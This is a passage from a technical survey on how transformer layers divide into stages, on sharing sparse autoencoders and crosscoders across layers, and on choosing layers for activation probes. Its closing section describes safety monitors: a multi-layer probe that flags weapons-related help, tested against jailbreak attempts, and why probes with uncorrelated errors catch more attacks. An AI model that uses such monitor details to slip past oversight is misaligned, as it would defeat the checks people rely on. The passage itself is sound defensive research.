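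This finding is compatible with stages but is only weak evidence for them. If the layers within a stage were interchangeable, one layer of the small model should predict every layer of the matching stage about equally well, and the good matches would form square blocks. Some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others, but the main pattern was a diagonal line, which gradual change would also produce.

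### Other places to draw the edges

Three other proposals each divide depth into three stages. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* gave models the same logic and maths questions in several languages. The similarity between two translations of a question rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the end. The similarity between different questions in the same language did the opposite. This is good evidence that the middle layers share a property, since their states depend more on a question's meaning than on its language.

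The paper's rule for finding the first edge is weaker. It puts the edge at the first layer where the curve of similarity between translations starts to bend the other way. In pure noise, the bend reverses at about 73% of steps, so the rule would usually find an edge within the first few layers. The study averaged 1,000 random draws, which reduces noise, but almost any slightly uneven curve would still produce an edge.

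The same paper tested which stage matters most by storing one stage's weights at 4-bit precision and measuring the loss in accuracy. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, one stage had only 2 layers and another had 18 or 20, so the larger stage could matter more because of its size. On grade-school maths, the paper named the two-layer stage as the bottleneck. The accuracy loss for that stage was about one percentage point larger than for the next stage, which is no more than the spread between repeated runs.

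Lombardo and colleagues fitted a tuned lens at each layer of eight models and found the directions in which it corrected the stream most. They then measured how much these directions overlapped between neighbouring layers. The overlap rose with depth, levelled off and then fell. They interpret this pattern as three stages, in which the model generates candidate tokens, narrows them down and outputs the chosen one. The stages took up 20%, 59% and 21% of depth on average.

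A smooth curve with no sharp edges can produce these proportions. The method splits a curve in the middle and places one edge in each half, at the point farthest from a straight line joining that half's two ends. For the smooth curve 1 − |2x − 1|³, where x is relative depth from 0 to 1, the method puts the edges at 21% and 79%, which gives stages of 21%, 58% and 21%. Lombardo and colleagues also found that smooth curves with a single peak fitted their data well. This good fit is at least as compatible with gradual change as with three stages, though they treat it as support for three stages.

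The mix-compress-refine account of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues has much sharper boundaries between stages. In the first stage, attention spreads widely and mixes information between tokens. In the second, massive activations appear on the first token, and many attention heads start to attend almost entirely to it. Because that token carries little information, these heads add almost nothing to the residual stream, and mixing largely stops. In the last stage, the massive activations fade and attention focuses on nearby tokens.

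Causal evidence also supports the boundary between mixing and compression. In Llama 3 8B, between 85% and 100% of heads normally attend mainly to the first token in the affected layers. Deleting the write that creates the massive activations reduced that share to zero. The compression of the states follows mathematically from the massive activations, so it is not independent confirmation. The boundary is real, but it mainly marks a change in how attention works. This evidence does not show whether the other tokens' states also start to do a different job there.

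| Stages | Source | Criterion | Models | Edges, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves: integrate, refine | Csordás and colleagues | Size and direction of writes; effect of skipping a layer; logit lens | Mainly Llama 3.1 70B, with checks on other Llama and Qwen models | About 50% |
| Conceptualization, reasoning, textualization | *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* | Similarity between translations of a question; cosine of at least 0.94 between neighbouring layers for "idle" reasoning layers | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2 7B Instruct | In Llama, 6%; "idle" layers start at 63% or 69%, depending on the task |
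| Propose, narrow down, write out | Lombardo and colleagues | Overlap in the directions that a tuned lens corrects most | Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, 1B–32B | About 20% and 79% |
| Detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling, residual sharpening | Lad and colleagues | Deletion and swapping; attention to nearby tokens; neuron types; logit lens | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models | Early layers, about 50%, and the last few layers |
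| Mix, compress, refine | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Massive activations on the first token; spread of attention | Models from 410M to 120B | About 20% and 85%, though the first edge can come after one layer |

In all five proposals the first and last layers are unusual, but the layers between them are divided differently. In two of them a stage boundary falls at the midpoint, while in the other three the midpoint is well inside the middle stage. All five could be correct, because they measure different things. If so, a model has no single set of stages, and an engineer has to choose the division based on the property that matters for the decision.

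### Edges that move

The same criterion can also put an edge in different places for different models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the transition in Pythia 410M at layer 5 for every input. In Llama 3 8B, almost every layer had massive activations, which leaves hardly any layers for a mixing stage. Massive activations developed in more than one step in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, so compression does not always start at a single edge.

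Whether depth divides into stages may also depend on architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the mix-compress-refine pattern in an ordinary transformer. It suggests that gated attention, which lets a model adjust how much information passes at each layer, may reduce or remove the need for an abrupt compression stage. Mixing in information from earlier layers may have a similar effect.

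Fixed percentages are also a problem when models differ in depth. In the Qwen2.5 family, Lombardo and colleagues found that the last stage had about the same number of layers in every model, while most of the extra layers in deeper models were in the middle stage. A last stage of six layers would take up 21% of a 28-layer model but only 9% of a 64-layer one. The near-constant length of the last stage is the best evidence in their study against a smooth curve that stretches with depth. It is hard to reconcile with Csordás and colleagues' finding, in the same family, that layers match best at equal relative depth.

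Where a stage begins can vary by task, even within a single model. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, the "idle" layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct started at layer 20 for some logic tasks and at layer 22 for another. On some datasets, Qwen2 7B Instruct had no idle layers.

Training also affects whether a model uses later layers for later steps of a calculation. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems, and these models did. The effect was stronger in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly. Fine-tuning Llama on such problems mostly failed to produce it.

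Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, looked at single tokens instead of averages. From a chosen layer of Pythia 410M onwards, they removed what attention adds at every position except the last, then measured how much the prediction at a given token changed. Starting the removal at a later layer generally changed the prediction less, but the effect didn't shrink steadily. It also shrank differently for the words "recognition" and "symbolic" in the same sentence, so there was no single layer at which attention stopped mattering for both.

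In a separate test, Nishikawa and colleagues removed either all the attention outputs or all the MLP outputs from a chosen layer onwards. Removing the MLP outputs from an early layer onwards lowered the rank of the model's original top token by several orders of magnitude. Removing the attention outputs had a much smaller effect. Since every layer contains both parts, a single stage label can hide the fact that one part has little effect left on the prediction while the other still has a large one. Nishikawa and colleagues call stages "coarse-grained emergent descriptors" of this uneven behaviour.

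They don't reject stages altogether. In the prompts they tested, the broad early, middle and late pattern stayed at roughly the same layers, while its strength and exact timing varied with the input. But they studied only one 24-layer model, showed detailed results for two prompts, and set no numerical threshold for deciding when a prediction had settled.

A result can fit a staged account without supporting it. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) looked for the best depth for reading off whether an answer was correct. In five models, it was between 56% and 70% of the way through, which the paper presents as support for early, middle and late roles. But a signal that rose and fell smoothly with depth, without any stages, would also have a single best depth. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best layer was also the shallowest one tested, so an earlier layer might have done better.

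### Stages that form during training

Synthetic languages let researchers study how a division of labour arises, because they know exactly what the model has to compute. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with three levels of rules. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the level below, and only the lowest level appears in the text. The model has to predict the last symbol of a sentence.

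A string of symbols can often be grouped in more than one way. The best possible method first builds candidate groupings from the bottom up, then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out those that don't fit.

The trained models organised their depth in a similar way. Parley trained probes for the hidden symbols at every layer. Early in training, the models relied on the last two or three symbols, and only the first few layers improved the prediction. By the end of training, probes could read the most abstract hidden symbol from about the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the layers gradually improved the prediction. The division was near the middle in both a 6-layer and a 12-layer model, which fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that deeper models spread the same computation over more layers.

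Parley also trained models on sentences in which every symbol expands into three, so the grouping is always known. A three-layer model handled one level of the grammar per layer, with no division into two halves. This suggests that the division comes from the need to resolve ambiguity, not from the transformer's design alone. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained on ambiguous sentences were also deeper. A three-layer model never reached the best possible score on those sentences, even with much longer training.

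The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a two-part organisation, but it is less clear whether it produces a sharp boundary between the parts. The second half improved the prediction step by step, and Parley used the probes to place the boundary at the middle. The models also learned to predict only the last symbol of each sentence, whereas a language model predicts every token.

Another way to test a staged account is to build it into a model before training. If late layers only refine the current token's prediction, they shouldn't need attention. *SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025) trained models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters with no attention in roughly the top third of the layers, adding a few MLPs to keep the number of parameters about the same. The largest reached a perplexity of 10.54, compared with 10.67 for the ordinary design. At the smaller sizes tested,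 performance got much worse when fewer than about half of the attention parts remained.

They also made each pair of neighbouring MLP-only layers share the same weights, which is a fairly direct test of whether the layers are interchangeable. Perplexity rose by only 0.2 to 0.4. These results support the idea of a late region that needs little attention and whose layers can do similar work. But a model trained without late attention can move attention's work to earlier layers, so the results don't show where an ordinary model has a boundary between stages. The main experiments also removed attention only from the top layers, so they can't show how much worse it would be to remove it elsewhere.

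### How to test for stages in a new model

The test below checks for edges sharper than gradual change would produce, then checks whether layers on the same side of an edge can replace one another.

1. **Prepare the data.** Use the kinds of text and the token positions that the decision concerns. Exclude tokens with massive activations, unless those are what the test is about, and set half of the texts aside to confirm any edge.
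2. **Measure at least three properties at every layer.** They should have as little in common as possible. The effect of skipping a layer on later tokens, the direction of its write, and the similarity between translations would be a reasonable set. The logit lens and counts of prediction neurons should count as one measure, because both use the output matrix.
3. **Compare each curve with smooth change.** Leave out the first two and last two layers, which often stand out anyway, and fit a smooth curve, such as a cubic, to the rest. Shuffle the differences between the data and this curve, add them back to it, and repeat until there are 99 artificial curves. Then run the same edge-finding method on all of them. A real edge should have a larger jump than the biggest one in at least 95 of the 99.
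4. **Check whether the measures agree.** In a 32-layer model, two measures that each marked one edge at random would agree to within two layers about 16% of the time. A third would also fall within two layers of the first in only about 2% of cases.
5. **Swap and replace layers at equal distances.** If the proposed edge is between layers 12 and 13, replace layer 12 with a copy of layer 11, then with a copy of layer 13. Gradual change predicts similar damage from both. A real edge predicts more damage from layer 13. Do the same on the other side of the edge, and compare swaps across it with swaps on either side.
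6. **Repeat the test on the reserved texts, then by task and type of token.** Easy and hard questions should be separate, as should words, numbers and punctuation. If the edge moves by several layers, report the range instead of one number.
7. **Compare the stages with arbitrary ones.** Divide the model into the same number of equal parts and use both divisions for the intended purpose, such as choosing which layers to prune. The proposed stages are useful only if they give better results.

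The shuffling in step 3 treats the differences at neighbouring layers as independent, which they often aren't, so a borderline result deserves little weight. A model also has only a few dozen layers, so the test can miss a modest edge. If no edge passes, it is safer to treat depth as continuous and base each decision on direct comparisons between the layers concerned.

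## Training one feature dictionary for several layers

Layers can share an SAE even if they don't divide into stages. One set of learned directions only has to describe the states at several layers well enough for the intended use.

The main reason to share one SAE across several layers is to reduce the number of parameters and the expense of labelling features. An SAE has an encoder matrix, which turns a state into feature activations, and a decoder matrix, which turns the activations back into a state. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) calculate the size of an SAE for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose states have 4,096 coordinates. With 32 features per coordinate, the two matrices hold 4,096² × 32 × 2 parameters, or about 1.07 billion. Training a separate SAE for each of the 32 layers would take about 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model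 has. Labelling the features can also cost thousands of dollars, even when a language model writes the labels.

Training a separate SAE for each layer repeats much of the same work. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which a model carries two features through five layers and combines them into a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs would learn 13 features, with five copies of each of the first two and three copies of the third. A researcher would then have to work out that these are copies of only three features, and randomness in SAE training makes the copies hard to match.

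### Group-SAE

Ghilardi and colleagues group similar layers and train one SAE for each group.

1. Run 10 million tokens through the model and average the angular distance between the states at every pair of layers.
2. Start with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merge the two closest groups until G remain. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between any layer in one and any layer in the other, a rule called complete linkage.
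3. Train one SAE per group, drawing each training state from a randomly chosen layer in the group.
4. Train a separate SAE for the last layer, where the stream is already in the format that the output matrix needs and reconstruction errors follow a different pattern.

Complete linkage matters when states drift gradually across layers, because it measures the distance between two groups by their most distant members. If groups merged whenever their nearest members were close, a chain of small steps could join the first layer to the last.

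To choose G, Ghilardi and colleagues define the Average Maximum Angular Distance, or AMAD:

AMAD(G) = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_G) / G

where D_g is the largest angular distance between any two layers in group g. They use the smallest G for which AMAD is below 0.2. An angular distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, or a cosine of 0.81. In Pythia 160M, AMAD is 0.231 with five groups and 0.179 with six, so the rule picks six. Counting from 0, the groups are layers 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10.

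Because the rule averages D across groups, individual groups can exceed the 0.2 threshold. Layer 2 is alone in its group, so its D is zero, while the five pairs average about 0.215. The published AMAD values imply that layers 7 and 8 are about 0.25 apart, or 45 degrees. An engineer who wants every group to stay below 0.2 has to check each D separately. The threshold comes from the three Pythia models used to test the method, where errors rose faster above 0.2, so other model families may need a different value.

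### How much grouping saves

Let A be the computation needed to run the model and record its states, T the computation needed to train one SAE, and L the number of layers. Then

saving = 1 − (A + GT) / (A + LT)

For Pythia 160M and a billion training tokens, the published totals imply that A is about 0.20 and T about 0.095, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. Twelve SAEs require 0.20 + 12 × 0.095 = 1.34 and six require 0.20 + 6 × 0.095 = 0.77, a saving of 1 − 0.77/1.34, or 42.5%. By the same formula, Ghilardi and colleagues report savings of 53.3% for Pythia 410M with nine groups and 53.7% for Pythia 1B with six.

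These figures appear to leave out the separate SAE for the last layer. The totals fit only if L counts all 12, 24 or 16 layers and G counts groups among the layers before the last. Including that SAE reduces the savings to about 35%, 50% and 48%.

Group SAEs save compute by training less on each layer. Each one is trained on a billion states in total, as a single-layer SAE is, so in a group of four each layer supplies only about 250 million. Training a separate full-size SAE for each layer on fewer tokens could use the same amount of compute, but Ghilardi and colleagues don't test this.

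### Similar groups against evenly spaced ones

They compare their groups with two alternatives that use the same amount of compute: the same number of evenly spaced groups, and a smaller SAE for every layer. In each cell below, the first number is the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained. The second is the rise in the model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the state at one layer. Both are averages over layers, and lower is better.

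| Method | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by similarity | 0.108; 6.01% | 0.138; 5.94% | 0.182; 6.43% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 0.114; 5.40% | 0.145; 6.01% | 0.189; 6.63% |
| Smaller SAE for every layer | 0.115; 7.37% | 0.146; 7.10% | 0.188; 8.10% |

Sharing a dictionary between layers accounts for most of the benefit to the model's predictions, and using similarity to choose which layers share one adds little. In Pythia 1B, evenly spaced groups reduced the rise in loss from 8.10% to 6.63%, and similarity-based groups reduced it only slightly further, to 6.43%. In Pythia 160M, similarity-based groups disturbed predictions more than evenly spaced groups did.

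Reconstruction shows the opposite pattern. Evenly spaced groups did about as well as the smaller SAEs, so nearly all of the 3% to 6% improvement comes from grouping layers by similarity. The effect on predictions is a better guide than reconstruction to what the model computes.

Pythia 160M is a weak test of the two groupings because they barely differ. Dividing 11 layers evenly into six groups also gives five pairs and one single layer, so the groupings can differ only in which layer is alone. The comparison omits variation between training runs, and some of the differences in the results are small enough to be noise.

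Compared with a full-size SAE for every layer, similarity-based grouping raised unexplained variance by about 0.015 and the loss by a further 0.6 percentage points. In a test of 64 features per SAE, automatically written labels described the shared features about as accurately as single-layer ones. A reasonable default is therefore to use evenly spaced groups of two or three layers, with a separate SAE for the last layer, and check angular distance to find layers that don't fit their group.

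### One SAE for the whole model

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the states from every layer, treating each layer's state as a separate example. For the same number of tokens, this takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer, but researchers have only one dictionary to label and can follow a feature from layer to layer.

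In three Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues' SAE for all layers reconstructed states about as well as single-layer SAEs, in a comparison that excluded the last layer. Ghilardi and colleagues found that using one SAE for all layers gave worse results than any other grouping. Training budgets may explain the difference, because Lawson and colleagues trained on every layer's state for each of a billion tokens, while Ghilardi and colleagues trained on one layer's state per token.

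Lawson and colleagues found that, across 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was often active at only one. For example, a feature might be active at layer 4 for one token and at layer 10 for another. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. They measured the variance of the layer numbers at which each feature was active. Across all tokens, the average feature's variance was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. Within a single token, the average feature's variance was about 1% to 10% of its variance across all tokens.

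One possible reason is that the stream represents the same information in different directions at different depths. Lawson and colleagues tested this by first applying a tuned lens to each layer's states to make their formats more similar. Features were then active in somewhat more layers for a given token, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Another possible reason is that their SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features for each state. A feature can drop out because others have become stronger, even if the model still represents it.

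They also tested directly whether layers can share an SAE by running single-layer SAEs on states from other layers. In Pythia 410M, the errors changed sharply between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5. If both papers count layers from 0, the nine groups that Ghilardi and colleagues chose for this model separate these two layers, but their seven-group version puts them together, so angular distance did not rank this break among the largest.

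### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets a feature point in a different direction at each layer. It reads a token's states at all the layers it covers and computes one shared code, f, from which a separate decoder for each layer reconstructs that layer's state:

f = ReLU(E₁x(1) + E₂x(2) + … + E_L x(L) + b)

reconstruction of x(l) = D_l f + c_l

E_l and D_l are the encoder and decoder for layer l, b and the c_l are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers, plus a penalty on each active feature proportional to the total length of its decoder vectors. A crosscoder feature is a pattern of activity across tokens, and its direction can change with depth, unlike a feature in a multi-layer SAE, which is a single direction.

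Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which shows that the separate SAEs were learning a lot of the same structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss as the SAEs, because every feature has an encoder and decoder vector at each of the 18 layers.

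The length of a feature's decoder vector at each layer shows how strongly the feature contributes to the reconstruction there. For most features, this length peaked at one layer and decreased on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many features had substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers.

A gradual rise in a feature's decoder length across layers has at least two possible explanations. Several layers may compute the feature together, each adding a part, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Or one layer may compute it and the next may amplify it. Decoder lengths can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher would need to trace the computation or remove individual layers' contributions.

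Feature directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even where a feature stayed strong. In a crosscoder trained on an MLP's input and output, many features appeared in both, often in quite different directions. This suggests that the drift occurs because the MLP passes such features on in a new direction, so the stream contains more than unchanged copies of earlier information.

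Lindsey and colleagues also restricted each feature to a window of K neighbouring layers, hoping to find a width that kept most of the benefit with less compute. The loss improved fairly steadily as K grew from 1 to 18, with no obvious best value. This suggests that the model has no natural group size, and that any grouping is a compromise between compute and accuracy.

### How many layers a feature depends on

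A feature can have long decoder vectors at every layer even if its activation depends on only one or two. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, published in May 2026, found this in crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero, measured the average relative change S_l in a feature's activation, and repeated this for each layer. They then computed

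functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₈) / (largest S_l)

The score is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. If zeroing one layer changes the activation by 80%, another by 40% and the other six by 5% each, the score is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. Standard crosscoders averaged about 2. The same ratio computed from decoder lengths was above 7, so the usual plots of decoder length had made the features look spread across far more layers.

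To change this, Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with layer masking. For each token, every layer's input had a 5% chance of being set to zero, but the crosscoder still had to reconstruct all eight layers. A feature that relied on one layer would fail whenever that layer was missing. They also built the encoders and decoders for all layers from a smaller set of shared weights. The two changes together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither did so alone.

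Features with high coherence tended to represent meanings such as US states or words for negative emotions, while features with low coherence detected digits or punctuation. Of the 16,384 features in each crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a language model classed 405 as meaningful in the standard crosscoder and 3,319 in the new one.

Masking lowered the new design's score when Demou and colleagues used the single best feature to classify texts. The score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect. On Gemma 2 2B, the design averaged 81.9 without masking and 73.0 with it, while single-layer SAEs scored 64.8 and standard crosscoders 51.2. But the SAEs reconstructed Gemma's states best, with a mean squared error of 1.58, compared with 2.07 for the masked design and 3.29 for the standard crosscoder.

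Low coherence isn't always a failure, although Demou and colleagues treat it as one. If eight layers carry the same information, a crosscoder can reasonably read it from whichever layer has the clearest signal. The coherence score describes which layers the encoder depends on, not where the model represents or uses the feature. Because masking trains the encoder to depend on many layers, high coherence in a masked crosscoder is also weak evidence that the model itself builds the feature over many layers.

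### Cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder predicts the output of part of a model from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with such transcoders, then traced how features influenced one another and the output on particular prompts. A feature that affects ten later layers appears once in the resulting graph instead of as a chain of copies.

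The shorter graph can leave out real steps. Suppose one layer turns A into B, and the next turns B into C. A cross-layer feature that detects A can write B at the first layer and C at the second. The predictions are correct, but the graph shows A causing C directly and omits the step from B to C. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this error in a small logical model whose true computation is known. Common sparsity penalties can encourage it, presumably because the penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models.

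### Training each SAE on what is new

Another way to avoid repeated features is to train each SAE only on what earlier layers don't predict. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) chooses a few layers and fits a linear map with an offset from each to the next. It trains the later layer's SAE on the difference between the actual state and the prediction, then adds the prediction back to reconstruct the state.

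In Pythia 1.4B, the shared dictionary explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs). But it preserved the model's predictions better when Poduval and colleagues replaced all four chosen layers with reconstructions of the unmodified model's states. When each replacement also changed the input to the next SAE, as it would in use, ordinary SAEs did better with few active features and the shared dictionary did better with 160 or more. In Gemma 2 9B, the shared dictionary roughly halved the rise in loss under this harder test. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs were usually better for one practical task, switching off features to remove a misleading association.

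### What a shared dictionary can hide

A shared SAE can easily miss a feature that exists at only one layer. If the feature appears on 1% of tokens at one layer in a group of four, it appears in only 0.25% of the training states, so learning a direction for it reduces the average training error less. Averaging unexplained variance over layers can also hide poor reconstruction at one of them. Values of 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.24 average 0.12, which looks acceptable.

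The first layers may be especially hard to cover with one dictionary. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 83% of first-layer features in Gemma 2 2B had no close match among second-layer directions. After the first few layer transitions, the share was under 5%. All three Pythia groupings put the first two layers together, though Pythia may differ from Gemma here. A missing match can mean that a feature has rotated instead of disappeared, but a shared SAE with one direction per feature could have trouble in either case.

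If a feature's direction turns by 45 degrees between two layers in a group, an SAE direction that fits the first layer picks up only 71% of the feature's strength at the second. The SAE may learn a direction between the two, or two separate features. A small angular distance between whole states doesn't rule this out, because a change in a small component can barely affect that distance, as with layer A in the three-number example.

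A model can use the same feature differently at different layers. Cho and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word or its variants. They subtracted one feature at a time from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, this lowered the score significantly more than removing comparable features did. Removing features from early layers mainly disrupted later layers, while removing them from late layers changed the output directly.

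The result also depended on the SAE. With the published LlamaScope SAEs, the word kept roughly its original rank after removal in 96% to 98% of cases, which suggests that other features at the same layer also carried it. With GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma 2 models, this happened in 62% to 71% of cases. These SAEs were trained on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. But Cho and colleagues found differences between two families of SAEs trained on the same Gemma models. Evidence that a feature matters in a single-layer SAE therefore needs to be tested again when switching to a shared one.

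### How to check a shared dictionary

The results should list reconstruction error and the effect on behaviour side by side for each layer. In this invented example, a group of three layers shows a problem only when behaviour is measured at layer 12.

| Layer | Unexplained variance: shared SAE | Unexplained variance: own SAE | Rise in loss: shared SAE | Rise in loss: own SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
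| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.0% | 5.5% |

A full check could run as follows.

1. **Measure reconstruction at each layer.** Use text that the SAE has not seen, of the kind it will be used on, and record the worst layer as well as the average.
2. **Replace one layer's state at a time.** Measure the rise in next-token loss and the change on the real task. If the SAE is for studying refusals, count refusals.
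3. **Replace all the layers together if they will be used together.** Poduval and colleagues compare the joint rise in loss with the sum of the separate rises. If two layers raise the loss by 0.10 each and by 0.35 together, 0.15 comes from their interaction, and the single-layer results understate the damage.
4. **Compare with simpler choices of equal cost.** These should include evenly spaced groups and full-size single-layer SAEs trained on fewer tokens. Training an SAE for every layer would cancel the saving, so the second comparison can use only the layers with the largest errors.
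5. **Test important features at every layer where people will use them.** Check that the label still fits, that the feature is active on the right tokens, and that switching it off has the intended effect. For a crosscoder, also zero each input layer in turn to see which ones the feature depends on.

If one layer fails, the simplest remedy is to give it its own SAE and retrain the shared one on the rest of the group. If several fail, smaller groups are a better choice.

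## Choosing which layers to monitor

Monitoring activations is easier than building a feature dictionary because a monitor detects only one property, such as whether a request is harmful, so everything else in the residual stream can change from layer to layer without affecting it. Someone building a monitor still has to decide whether a probe trained at one layer will work at others, and how many layers to read. Similarity between layers' states helps somewhat with the first decision but is a poor guide to the second, because reading two layers with nearly identical states can still provide more evidence than reading one.

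### Moving a probe to another layer

A linear probe scores a state x as w·x + b. Moving the probe from layer l to a later layer m changes the score by w·(x(m) − x(l)). This change can flip the probe's classification even when the two states have high cosine similarity, as with layer A in the three-number example. A transfer test measures the effect directly. The engineer trains a probe at every layer, applies each one unchanged at all the others, and records the results in a grid.

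Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran this test on Gemma 3 27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a preference score for each task, and trained probes to predict that score from activations at the token that ends the user's message. On new tasks, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true scores was about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, peaking at 0.825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly.

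A probe trained at any layer from about 26 onwards worked well at any other layer in that range. Probes transferred poorly between the early and late layers in both directions. The weight vectors of probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29 to 59, so the early layers held much of the information in a form that late probes couldn't detect. Among the late layers, the weight vectors of distant layers had a cosine as low as 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, yet the probes still made good predictions at each other's layers. Comparing probe directions therefore can't replace testing their predictions at other layers.

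The best layer for reading a model's state may differ from the best layer for changing it. When Gilg and colleagues added the preference direction to a task's tokens, it affected the model's choice mostly between layers 17 and 26. In another test, they replaced the state at the end of the user's message with one from a prompt that listed the tasks in the opposite order. This often flipped the choice at layers 28 to 34 but almost never at layer 35, although probes could still read the preference at layer 59. A monitor that only raises an alert can therefore use late layers, but a system that corrects the model's states has to act earlier.

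Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, found a different pattern in a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B. Greek allows the subject to come before or after the verb, and they trained probes to distinguish the standard (canonical) order from the non-canonical one. Probes trained at layers from roughly 5 to 19 also worked at many of the other layers in that range. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together did worse than chance at a run of early layers, where it classified 99.3% of non-canonical sentences as canonical.

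The same probe also classified 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical, so it gave nearly every sentence the same label. A wrong offset b would be enough to cause this without a reversal. Resetting the threshold can correct a wrong offset, as it can after pruning, but not a wrong ranking. The better evidence for a reversal is that the AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, was below chance, and that the probe weights changed sign around layer 22. However, the probes used only four summary statistics per layer (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) instead of the full state, so the result can't show that a direction in the residual stream reversed.

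Linear probes, unlike SAEs, train so quickly that there is usually no reason to share one between layers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained and scored a separate probe at every layer in about 30 seconds on one GPU, using 5,000 examples.

### Why a similar layer can add evidence

The best evidence for reading many layers comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper from January 2026, in which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe joined a token's states at all layers into one vector, with a separate weight for every coordinate. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations and tested the probe on attacks from about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards.

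About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes on fewer layers all let more through. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer. The probes on fewer layers also had fewer weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra layers and how much from the larger probe.

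Neighbouring layers hold almost the same states, so it may seem odd that reading all of them helps. One reason is that averaging reduces noise. Suppose K layers each have a probe, and each probe's score is the true signal plus an error with variance σ². If the errors of any two probes have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

The table shows this for five probes, assuming normally distributed errors, harmful inputs that score two standard deviations above harmless ones on each probe, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs.

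| Probes | Correlation of errors | Size of error, relative to one probe | Harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1.00 | 37% |
| Five | 0.9 | 0.96 | 40% |
| Five | 0.5 | 0.77 | 60% |
| Five | 0 | 0.45 | 98% |

If the probes' errors have a correlation of 0.9, sixty probes would catch only 41%. Averaging neighbouring layers should therefore give a small gain that soon levels off, while combining layers whose probes make different mistakes helps far more. Similarity scores don't measure this correlation, because they compare whole states rather than a particular probe's errors. It has to be measured on labelled examples, separately for harmful and harmless inputs.

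The same principle applies to combining a probe with other kinds of monitor. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging their probe's score with that of a separate language model trained as a classifier caught more attacks than averaging the scores of two such classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other.

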